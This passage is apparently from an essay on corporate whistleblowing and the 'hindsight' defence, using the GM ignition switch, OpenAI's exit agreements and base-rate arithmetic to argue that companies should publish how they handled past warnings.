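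The defence also weakens as evidence accumulates. By 2012 some GM staff knew that the switch could disable the airbags, so they were no longer choosing among 200 vague worries. The defence does not apply to OpenAI's exit agreements, because seeing what the contracts said required no prediction. It also does not justify punishing people who raise concerns, since a company that wants to hear from the four people who turn out to be right needs the 196 who turn out to be wrong to keep reporting too.

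The invented example assumes that 2 per cent of concerns are serious, but outsiders rarely know the real figure. If 20 of the 200 concerns were serious, one flagged by the same review would have a 45 per cent chance of being serious. If only one were serious, the chance would be about 4 per cent. A company that says its critics are relying on hindsight could support that claim by publishing how many similar warnings it received, how it investigated them and how many proved wrong.
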